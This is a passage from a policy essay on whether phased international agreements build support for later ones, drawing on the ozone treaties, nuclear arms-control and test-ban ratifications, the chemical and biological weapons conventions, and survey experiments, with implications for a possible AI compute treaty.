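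The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 called for a freeze on CFC production, then a 20 percent cut by 1994 and a further 30 percent by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. The Senate approved it on March 14, 1988, after two minutes of debate. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988) gives the result as 83-0.

On paper, this is a clear example of a phased agreement. Levitsky's *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* calls the protocol a "supplemental agreement" to the convention, which the United States had ratified in August 1986. But the convention did not enter into force until September 1988, six months after the Senate had approved the protocol, so senators could not learn from how the convention worked in practice. It had, however, given the negotiators a mandate and a series of meetings, including technical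 workshops in 1986 where delegates could discuss the costs of different controls before bargaining over them.

The science changed much more than the institutions did in those three years. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention, British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At the end of September 1987, two weeks after the signing in Montreal, an American-led team that had flown aircraft into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing it. Neither discovery depended on the convention. Senators voting in March 1988 had far better reasons to fear CFCs than the delegates in Vienna did, and this alone could explain the unanimous vote.

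American producers and users of CFCs had also changed their position. They opposed new controls in the early 1980s, but in September 1986 their main lobby group supported an international limit on growth in production. The companies had reason to expect national rules even without a treaty, because environmentalists had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a timetable for a decision. A treaty would at least put foreign competitors under the same limits. The threat of national regulation probably did more to change the companies' position than the Vienna Convention did.

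Cheap substitutes are a weaker explanation for the 1988 vote, because for many uses they did not yet exist. DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop them within several years if regulation made the investment worthwhile. Ten days before the Senate voted, the company was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. It reversed itself only after the Senate had approved the protocol. On March 24, after a major scientific review found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The protocol's limits created a market for substitutes, which gave the companies that developed them a reason to welcome a complete phaseout.

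So the convention did little to produce the 83-0 vote, but the protocol, which set real limits, changed what companies wanted. This history fits Dewatripont and Roland's advice to begin with reforms that create constituencies for later ones well. The climate treaties are a reason not to credit the framework-and-protocol design itself. Governments used that design again for the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, describes two years of hard negotiations before governments concluded the protocol, and the United States never ratified it.

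### Adjustments and amendments

The Montreal Protocol became much stricter after 1988, and most of the cuts to its original limits needed no further Senate vote. The protocol provides two ways to change its rules.

An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers. The parties try to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a special majority. The new limit binds every party about six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no country has to ratify it. Adding new chemicals or new kinds of duty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

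In London in 1990, the parties used an adjustment to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phaseout by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The EPA's *Montreal Protocol* archive lists an announcement of the accelerated phaseout on November 25, 1992. At both meetings the parties also adopted amendments that covered other chemicals, and the London amendment created a fund to help developing countries comply. The United States had to ratify these amendments separately, and it did.

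A senator who approved the protocol in 1988 had therefore consented to a procedure that could double the required cut. This procedure removes the need for a second vote, which is different from winning votes for a second treaty. Legislators approving a treaty with staged obligations can read the final limit beforehand, but under the ozone rules they knew only which chemicals the limits might cover and who would decide.

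In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to match any faster phase-out schedule adopted under the Montreal Protocol, which gave the executive a domestic statute to act under. Without such a statute, decisions that treaty members make after ratification can have little force in American courts. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered a decision less formal than a schedule change, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, and held that it was not binding domestic law. The judges worried about letting an international body make American law after the Senate had approved the treaty.

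An AI treaty could borrow the ozone procedure by letting its members lower a cap on training runs as computing becomes more efficient. Supporters would need only one ratification, but as with a staged treaty, they would face the objections to a strict cap at the first vote. The ozone procedure attracted little opposition in 1988, when the treaty covered a few chemicals made by a few producers. Powers to tighten limits on general-purpose AI would affect many more companies and the armed forces.

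### Kigali

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases that do not harm the ozone layer. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace the chemicals that the protocol phased out. Because the treaty did not already cover HFCs, governments had to amend it, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* resolution put the amendment to the usual two-thirds vote.

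The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on September 21, 2022, by 69 votes to 27. Democrats and allied independents held only 50 seats, so at least 19 of the votes came from Republicans, and the amendment would have failed without most of them. Weeks earlier, the same Senate had split 50-50 on the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of climate and energy spending. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* argues that the votes differed because the amendment did not touch fossil fuels and companies saw no disadvantage in it.

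Many companies wanted the Kigali Amendment ratified. *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*, from Inside Climate News, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard. The article also cites an estimate by the air conditioning and refrigeration industry that the amendment would add 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. The figure is a lobby's own, but it is what the industry told senators. American companies had spent three decades replacing one refrigerant with another under the Montreal Protocol, and several now had newer products to sell in place of HFCs.

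The Montreal Protocol's trade measures added to the pressure. From the beginning, they restricted trade in controlled chemicals between members and non-members, so that a country could not profit by staying out and supplying everyone else. The Kigali Amendment applies similar restrictions to HFCs from 2033. After the vote, Senator John Kennedy's office argued in *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage* that failure to ratify would have left the United States with fewer trading partners and helped China. Kennedy is a conservative Republican from Louisiana, where companies make refrigerants, so he had a local reason to vote yes in addition to the national one created by the trade rules.

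A rival explanation is that senators gave up little by voting for the treaty. WRI's *U.S. Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Phase Down HFC Emissions* (2022) notes that Congress had passed a bipartisan law on HFCs in 2020, and that the Biden administration had finalized a rule under it to cut HFCs by 85 percent within 15 years. The treaty vote would therefore have little direct legal effect at home, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022). One senator said in the Congressional Record (2022) that he supported ratification because the implementing legislation was already in place.

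The two explanations fit together. The protocol had helped to create an industry that wanted HFC limits. That industry lobbied for the 2020 law, which needed no two-thirds majority, and the law made ratification easy. But ratification took almost six years. The Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022) reports that a group of Republicans asked President Trump to submit the amendment during his first term, but he never did. Support in the Senate cannot lead to ratification until a president submits the agreement.

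Kigali is the best evidence among the ozone votes that one agreement can build support for another, because the votes it needed came from people who usually oppose climate policy. But it was also a favorable case, because the companies that had to give up the old product could sell the new one. A company that trains the largest AI models would have no obvious replacement to sell if a treaty forbade it to train larger ones.

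### What INF inspections gave START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline in 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each country could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice and kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

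In May 1988, Senate leaders delayed the floor debate on the INF Treaty until the United States and the Soviet Union had settled several disputes over how inspections would work. The Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

When START I came to the Senate in 1992, the inspectors had four years of experience. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States had created for the INF Treaty, would also carry out the START inspections. START also used permanent monitoring at missile plants. In 1989 the two governments had agreed to hold trial inspections before they finished the treaty, so that each side could practice procedures such as counting the warheads on a missile. Senators who asked whether Moscow would let Americans into its missile bases could therefore look at earlier inspections instead of relying on a promise.

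The success of INF inspections suggested that the Russians would admit inspectors under START, but not that the inspectors' count would be accurate. INF inspectors had to confirm that a whole class of missiles was gone, and a single one found after the deadline would have been a violation. START allowed each side to keep thousands of warheads, so inspectors had to count what remained.

Experience with the INF Treaty also gave opponents an argument. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required Moscow to destroy, and that Soviet negotiators had not mentioned them. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty and no longer owned them. A first agreement that tests a partner's honesty may produce evidence of dishonesty, or evidence that each side interprets differently.

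It is difficult to credit the INF Treaty with the 93-6 vote on START I. Negotiations on long-range weapons had begun in 1982, so START was a parallel project that took longer, not a second phase planned after the first. The Soviet Union had also dissolved in December 1991, before the Senate voted. By then the treaty's main effect was to reduce a collapsed rival's arsenal, which gave many senators who had distrusted Soviet leaders a new reason to support it. The INF Treaty almost certainly improved START's inspection rules and made them easier to defend, but the number of opponents did not fall, with five senators voting against the INF Treaty in 1988 and six against START.

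### How the Duma stopped START II

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one. The Senate approved it on January 26, 1996, by 87 votes to 4. Russia did not follow quickly, which suggests that inspections and earlier cuts were not enough to make the next treaty easy to ratify.

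Instead the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, delayed ratifying the treaty for years. The Communists had become its largest party in the December 1995 elections. Many deputies thought the terms unfair, because land-based missiles with several warheads were the core of Russia's force, and Russia would have to build expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up with the Americans. They also objected to NATO expansion and American plans for missile defense. The Duma put off a vote in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and again in 1999 after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

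The delay created more treaties to ratify. By 1997 Russia could no longer meet the original deadline of 2003, so the two governments signed a protocol that moved it to the end of 2007. That protocol also needed the Senate's approval. That year they also signed agreements clarifying which defenses the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed.

The Duma finally approved START II on April 14, 2000, by 288 votes to 131, after new elections and with Vladimir Putin's backing. It stipulated that Russia would not bring the treaty into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the ABM agreements. President Clinton never submitted these to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty altogether. The United States withdrew from that treaty on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia announced it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which never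 entered into force.

The earlier agreements had produced the working inspections, experienced officials and years of mostly good compliance that advocates of phasing predict. None of this answered the Duma's objections, which concerned the balance of forces and American policy on other matters. Good inspections can persuade legislators who fear cheating, but they do little to persuade those who think the terms favor the other side even if everyone complies.

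In 1988 the Soviet legislature approved the INF Treaty because the leadership wanted it to, but by 1996 Russia had an elected parliament that could refuse and that Yeltsin did not control. Putting the START II limits into START I would have avoided a Duma vote, but the two governments might not have reached a treaty in 1991. The case shows that a phased agreement must survive political changes in every country whose ratification it needs, and that a long delay can leave the original text out of date.

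### Why repeated ratification proves little

Statistical studies of ratification offer larger samples than these few cases. Most estimate how likely a country is to ratify in a given year if it has not yet done so, and compare countries with different governments, incomes or alliances. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research on environmental treaties, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) note that every study they cover treats the ratification of each treaty as independent of the others. Those studies therefore cannot show whether one treaty affects the next.

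Countries that are willing to ratify a demanding second agreement are usually willing to ratify the first as well, so the two ratifications will be correlated even if the first has no effect. Researchers call this the selection problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 countries are keen on environmental treaties and ratify any given one with a probability of 90 percent, that 40 are reluctant and do so with a probability of 20 percent, and that the first treaty changes nobody's mind. On average, 62 countries ratify the first treaty, 54 of them keen and 8 reluctant. About 81 percent of those go on to ratify the second, compared with 31 percent of the countries that stayed out of the first. A researcher who saw only these percentages might conclude that joining the first treaty had made countries much more likely to join the second.

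The climate treaties make the problem worse because a country had to join the 1992 convention before it could join the Kyoto Protocol, so every Kyoto member would have been a convention member whatever effect the convention had. Von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, studied ratification of both. She found that soft commitments attract many countries, while harder ones may deter the countries that would have to change the most. Provisions that give governments flexibility in meeting their targets can reduce this tension. Her results strongly supported this for one such provision but tended to go the other way for another. Bellelli and colleagues note that two treaties on one subject are a narrow basis for conclusions about environmental agreements in general.

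Her finding still matters for phased agreements. If nearly every country joins a soft first step, membership is weak evidence of which countries will accept the limits that follow, and the countries most likely to drop out are those whose behavior most needs to change.

In *International regime formation revisited*, Perrin and Bernauer (2010) studied a longer sequence, the European agreements on cross-border air pollution. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1979 and added protocols on sulfur, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants over the next two decades. Perrin and Bernauer tested whether a country's decision to ratify depended on which other countries had ratified, since other countries' decisions can indicate what a protocol will cost or how a government's reputation will suffer if it stays out. They found that these international influences mattered as much as domestic ones.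 A country may therefore ratify a series of protocols because its neighbors do, even if the earlier ones changed no opinions at home. McLean and Stone reach a similar conclusion about Kyoto, finding that European countries ratified it together and that the European Union offered other countries inducements such as membership.

The survey by Bellelli and colleagues also cites a study of 200 environmental agreements in which stricter obligations reduced ratification, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. A first agreement with serious monitoring and modest limits might therefore lose little support and still produce evidence. A second study, of 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that countries whose constitutions require a parliamentary supermajority are less likely to ratify, as Putnam's reasoning about win-sets would predict.

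US Senate votes also have a selection problem, because presidents seldom press for a vote they expect to lose. The treaties that reach a vote therefore tend to have more support than treaties in general. Clinton withheld the ABM agreements from the Senate, so they do not appear in any count of defeats, even though fear that the Senate would reject them ended START II.

### Experiments with pledges

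Researchers can't randomly assign first agreements to countries, but they can get around the selection problem by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of a country's future. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked American adults in late 2018 to imagine the United States a few years later. Some, chosen at random, read that the government had joined the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets, and had pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years. The others read that it had refused to join. All then compared three policies: a 25 percent cut that would raise household energy bills by $32 a month, a 10 percent cut costing $10 a month, and no new laws.

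Among the 2,230 people in this first experiment, the pledge raised the share who preferred the 25 percent cut to no action from 64 to 78 percent. It had a larger effect on the choice between the two cuts, raising the share who preferred the deeper one from 36 to 65 percent. Both Republicans and Democrats responded to the pledge. Among Republicans, support for the 25 percent cut over no action rose from 46 to 66 percent.

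A second experiment, with 1,574 people, varied the cost. At $64 a month, the pledge still raised support for the deeper cut from 27 percent to a majority of 63 percent. At $128, it raised support from 19 to 45 percent, short of a majority.

A third experiment, with 1,248 people, changed the pledge itself to 10 or 30 percent. The table combines its results with those of the first experiment.

| US pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no action | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no action |
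|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

The 10 percent pledge made people more willing to act, but less willing to do more than the pledge required. Support for the deeper cut over the smaller one was 8 points lower than with no pledge. Tingley and Tomz's explanation is that people use their government's announced target as a reference point and judge a policy partly by whether it meets that target, so a low target makes a low effort look adequate. The 8-point difference is less certain than the results within the first experiment because it compares people in two separate experiments, but the pattern across the table is consistent.

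This is a real danger for a phased agreement, where the hope is that a modest commitment prepares the public for a larger one. If a government pledged to cap only the very largest AI training runs, voters might regard that as the proper limit. An incident channel would carry less of this risk because it announces no target. Tingley and Tomz suggest that governments can leave room for stronger pledges later, as the Paris Agreement does, but they did not test what happens when a government replaces a weak pledge with a strong one.

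Related experiments suggest that foreign governments' actions also affect public support. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that criticism from abroad increased Americans' support for keeping a Paris pledge. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries. They found that a government's unconditional pledge raised support abroad for ambitious policy, but a pledge to act if others do, which is how most arms control works, did not.

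These experiments measure public opinion, but a treaty needs senators' votes. The main study also told people which policies would break the pledge, whereas in a real campaign the other side would dispute this. Opinion on the actual Paris Agreement has been steadier than the experiments might suggest. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite Trump Withdrawal, Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement* reports that overall support has not changed since 2023, when 68 percent of Americans favored taking part. Democratic support has been steady since 2016. Support among Republicans, whose senators' votes a climate treaty would need, dipped in 2017 when a president of their own party announced that the United States would leave.

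## Whether a first agreement removes the pressure for more, tested on nuclear tests and chemical weapons

A low pledge can make a low effort look adequate. A first agreement might also weaken support for the next one by ending the part of a problem that people can see. This argument has four premises:

1. Public pressure for an agreement comes from a visible harm.
2. A partial treaty ends that harm, or seems to.
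3. People then turn their attention to other things.
4. The harder part of the problem, which the treaty left out, loses the supporters it needs.

In the data-center example, the first agreement satisfied the pivotal senators, whereas here it satisfies the voters who were pressing them. The senators may want the same things as before, but they now lose less voter support by doing nothing.

Governments split two weapons problems in this way, and the later votes went in opposite directions.

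| Treaty | What it bans | Signed | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | 1963 | 80-19 (1963) |
| Two threshold treaties | Underground nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons | 1974 and 1976 | 98-0 (1990) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | 1996 | 48-51 (1999) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and keeping biological weapons | 1972 | 90-0 (1974) |
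| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | 1993 | 74-26 (1997) |

### Fallout and the moratorium

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, made testing a public issue. American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread fallout over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In 1959 strontium-90, which is radioactive and collects in bones, began to turn up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a national fallout scare and the campaign against testing that it produced. President Eisenhower cited people's worries about radiation when he ordered a study of a test ban in 1956, according to the History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*.

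The first step was a moratorium on nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three stopped for nearly three years, without a vote in any legislature.

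The pause in nuclear testing did not end the protests. In late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, and the following May thousands attended a rally against the arms race in Madison Square Garden. People had reason to keep paying attention, because fallout from the 1958 tests was still coming down and any of the three governments could resume testing at any time. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests.

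### Why the 1963 treaty was partial

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban stalled over inspections, because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, later considered 8 to 10 enough, and might have settled for 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never offered more than three, and by July 1963 he would not accept even one because he thought the inspectors would be spies (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets did not overlap.

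The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, and the negotiators finished in less than two weeks. So the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not replace a comprehensive treaty that was ready to sign, and any damage it did to the prospects for a comprehensive ban came later.

President Kennedy also had to make concessions to win the Senate's consent. The treaty would have failed if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had testified against it. They set four conditions, known as safeguards: an aggressive program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better means of monitoring Soviet testing. Kennedy agreed, the chiefs gave their grudging support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the required two-thirds.

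### What happened to the movement

Public attention to nuclear weapons fell sharply after the treaty. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Boyer reports that the figure was 16 percent by 1965, though the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* dates that figure to 1964. Magazines ran far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union's conventions had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but its spring 1964 convention drew 25, and the group disbanded.

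The timing fits the argument, but the two polls are five or six years apart and can't show that the treaty caused the drop. The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in October 1962, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Those who remained soon put much of their energy into opposing the Vietnam War. Boyer himself also lists enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power and the growing complexity of nuclear strategy as causes, neither of which had much to do with the treaty.

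One of the causes Boyer gives, a loss of immediacy, does lead back to the treaty. After 1963 the superpowers tested out of sight, and news of fallout drifting over towns and farms stopped. Kimball and Boese, who admire the treaty, agree that it reduced the pressure for a comprehensive ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race.

Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step," and Boyer says that people welcomed it as the start of a process that would end the nuclear danger. They lost interest anyway, but not permanently. Although the treaty had ended one visible harm and tests were still underground, the public became alarmed again in the early 1980s when relations between the superpowers got worse. Fear of nuclear war produced a campaign to freeze both arsenals, which drew about a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982.

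### Testing underground

Boyer notes that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. This is true but a little misleading, because the earlier period includes the testing moratorium. By the standard counts, there were 183 American tests from 1958 to 1962 and 229 from 1964 to 1968. All but 10 of the 183 took place in 1958 and 1962. There were 96 tests in 1962, far more than in any year after the treaty, when the number ranged from 38 to 56. The treaty therefore made a steady program of about 46 tests a year politically easy, but it didn't speed up testing.

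That program affected the later treaty more than the number of tests did. An essay in The New York Review of Books called the 1963 treaty a "bonanza for the military" because the laboratories learned to do underground almost everything they had done in the air, including work on missile defenses and on missiles with several warheads. The safeguards also promised the laboratories money and a permanent mission. Dewatripont and Roland advise that a first step should create supporters for the next, but Kennedy's bargain strengthened institutions that had good reason to oppose a comprehensive ban. This problem is separate from public apathy and might have hurt the comprehensive ban even if the marches had continued.

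The next step was small and slow. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. The Senate did not approve them until 1990, when it voted 98-0. President Carter had set them aside to negotiate a comprehensive ban, so in his case pursuing a full treaty delayed ratification of the partial ones. President Reagan then wanted better verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test site, and in 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules before the Senate vote.

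In this case, a trial helped resolve doubts about verification. But the senators who voted yes were agreeing to give up only very large tests, which the United States had already stopped conducting, so the vote showed little about whether they would agree to end testing altogether.

### The defeat of 1999

By the 1990s a comprehensive ban had substantial support in Congress. In 1992 both houses passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months and set a date for ending them, and the United States has not tested since. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Several causes besides public indifference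 could explain such a large defeat.

*Reliability of the weapons.* At the hearings, the former defense secretary James Schlesinger argued that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline without tests. The Arms Control Association reports that he also objected to the ban being permanent and said the program meant to replace testing would not be fully operational for another ten years. Supporters replied that a future president could withdraw if a vital weapon could no longer be judged safe and reliable. Kennedy had answered a similar worry in 1963 by promising more underground tests, but Clinton could not make that promise under a treaty that banned them.

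*Verification.* Very small tests might escape detection, but the treaty's supporters said these would have no military significance. Opponents did not think compliance could be guaranteed, and Time's *Is It Trick or Treaty* considered this a valid point. It cited Iraq, which officials had judged to be in compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the Gulf War exposed its nuclear program.

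*Partisanship.* Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on the treaty for more than two years. Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, also blames the White House for making no effort in that time to win over Republicans interested in foreign policy, such as John Warner and Richard Lugar. The Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges earlier in 1999. *Senate-Test Ban Vote* (Swan, 1999) reports that only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

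In July all 45 Democratic senators wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, to demand hearings. When he suddenly offered to hold a vote within days, they accepted, then found they were far short of the votes they needed. According to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), leaders of both parties tried to put off the vote, probably until 2001, but could not agree on terms.

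Scheduling explains why the treaty lost a vote instead of going back to the committee, but not why it was 19 votes short. Even Warner, who wanted a delay, opposed the treaty as written. Partisanship explains more, but 29 Republicans had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, when the party had the same number of seats, Lott was leader and Helms ran the committee. Relations between the parties had worsened, but the test ban also faced an objection that the chemical treaty did not, from people who cared about the nuclear deterrent. Doubts about the weapons, in a hostile Senate, are the most convincing explanation for the result.

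Public indifference probably contributed at an earlier stage. Senators who supported the treaty cited overwhelming public approval, as Disarmament Diplomacy reports, but Helms could still keep it in committee for two years with few political consequences. In 1963 the Senate had approved the limited ban seven weeks after the signing, which the Arms Control Association's *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate* attributes partly to strong antinuclear feeling. Many people told pollsters in the 1990s that they favored a test ban, but few were still afraid of fallout in their children's milk.

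The case also raises doubts about how much polls can predict. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) studied more than 500 surveys and four American arms control efforts. He concluded that support of 60 to 69 percent can overcome powerful opponents inside the government, and that support above 80 percent defeats all opposition. If support was as overwhelming in 1999 as the senators said, it should have been enough. Graham adds that the effect depends on how well politicians understand public opinion and campaign on it, which may be where the treaty's supporters failed.

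Nobody can say whether a comprehensive ban would have passed if the superpowers had kept testing in the open air. Continued testing would also have exposed people to more fallout. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Supporters of a comprehensive ban who opposed the 1963 treaty to keep up the pressure would have been asking people to accept that danger in the hope of a better treaty later.

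### Separating germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and keep them. Diplomats usually discussed the two kinds of weapon together until a British working paper on biological warfare, which CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates to August 6, 1968. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) describes the paper as a proposal for a separate treaty. Britain presented a full draft in Geneva the following July, as Hansard records.

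Britain argued that governments could settle the easier problem, banning biological weapons, at once. Germs spread unpredictably and might infect the side that used them, so generals had little use for them. Chemical weapons had already killed soldiers in large numbers, several armies wanted to keep them as a deterrent, and inspectors would have to check ordinary chemical factories.

The Soviet Union, its allies and some non-aligned countries objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would undermine the Geneva Protocol, make chemical weapons look acceptable by comparison and reduce the pressure to ban them. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, after President Nixon had renounced biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. As a concession to the objectors, Article IX of the convention committed members to negotiate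 in good faith towards an early ban on chemical weapons.

The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1974 by 90 votes to 0. Although the treaty was easy to approve, the Foreign Relations Committee had held it back, along with the Geneva Protocol, until the administration settled its position on chemicals that American forces had used in Vietnam, namely tear gas and herbicides.

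The argument's second premise fits this case badly. Most of the harms that had angered Americans came from chemicals, including those used in Vietnam and the nerve gas that people blamed for the death of more than 6,000 sheep near an Army proving ground in Utah in March 1968. A treaty on biological weapons did nothing about these harms. Nixon's other decisions may have done more to calm the public, since he also renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons, and the United States stopped making them in 1969 and did not resume until 1987.

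Talks on a chemical weapons ban went on through the 1970s without producing a treaty. Then Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands in Halabja in 1988. The Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspections, the Cold War ended, and governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The U.S. Senate approved it on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds. The American chemical industry had supported it, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join.

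### Whether the delay counts against separation

The objectors had predicted that a separate treaty on biological weapons would set back the chemical ban, and 25 years passed between the signing of the biological convention and the Senate's vote on the chemical one. But the delay counts against separating the two only if a joint ban would have come sooner, which seems unlikely. The Soviet Union did not accept the necessary inspections until the late 1980s, and in 1972 the American military was not ready to give up its chemical stockpile without them. If Britain had agreed to keep the two subjects together, there would probably have been no treaty on either for another twenty years.

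Article IX did little to speed up the negotiations either. It kept the subject on the agenda, which has some value, but set no deadline and no penalty for failure. The preamble of the 1963 test ban had also committed its members to keep negotiating for an end to all tests, and the comprehensive treaty still isn't in force.

The separation may have done more harm to the biological ban, which has no inspectors because governments settled it early and quickly. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. If governments had waited until 1993 to ban biological weapons, those weapons might have come under the same inspections as chemical ones. But a laboratory growing germs is harder to check than a tank of nerve agent, and delaying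 the ban by twenty years would also have done harm.

Eventual ratification is also a low standard. Iraq used chemical weapons during the delay, although the Geneva Protocol already forbade it. A government that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would gain little from a cap on training that the Senate did not approve until the 2050s. For that government, a first agreement has to make the second one come sooner, and neither the nuclear test treaties nor the chemical weapons treaties give much reason to expect this.

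### Experiments on small steps and support for larger ones

Experiments offer a cleaner test than the weapons cases, though the best ones concern energy and climate policy at home.

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, used survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the country shut down most of its reactors and households saved electricity to prevent blackouts. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes the main survey, which went to 12,000 people about four years later. Half of them, chosen at random, read about the energy-saving campaign and ticked off what they had done to save power. The rest either read about it without a checklist or read nothing. Those who filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to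 support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also rated energy and the environment as a lower national priority.

Werfel's explanation is that people who think about their own efforts conclude that the country is making enough progress. But he assigned people to report their savings, not make them, so the experiment measures the effect of a reminder. In a follow-up, a reminder of one easy act, such as recycling, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

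Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested the choice between a small measure and a large one more directly. They ran six experiments, mostly about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge," a rule that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. They varied either whether participants could choose the nudge as well as the tax, or which of the two participants decided on first.

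| People compared | What the second group saw | Support for the tax, first group | Support for the tax, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Nudge and tax together | 70% | 55% |
| 401 | Nudge and tax together | 72% | 63% |
| 399 | Nudge and tax together, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| about 400 | Nudge and tax together, with the tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 | Nudge first, then tax | 61% | 43% |
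| 321 public policy graduates | Nudge first, then tax | 76% | 59% |
| 379 | Nudge first, then tax | 70% | 60% |

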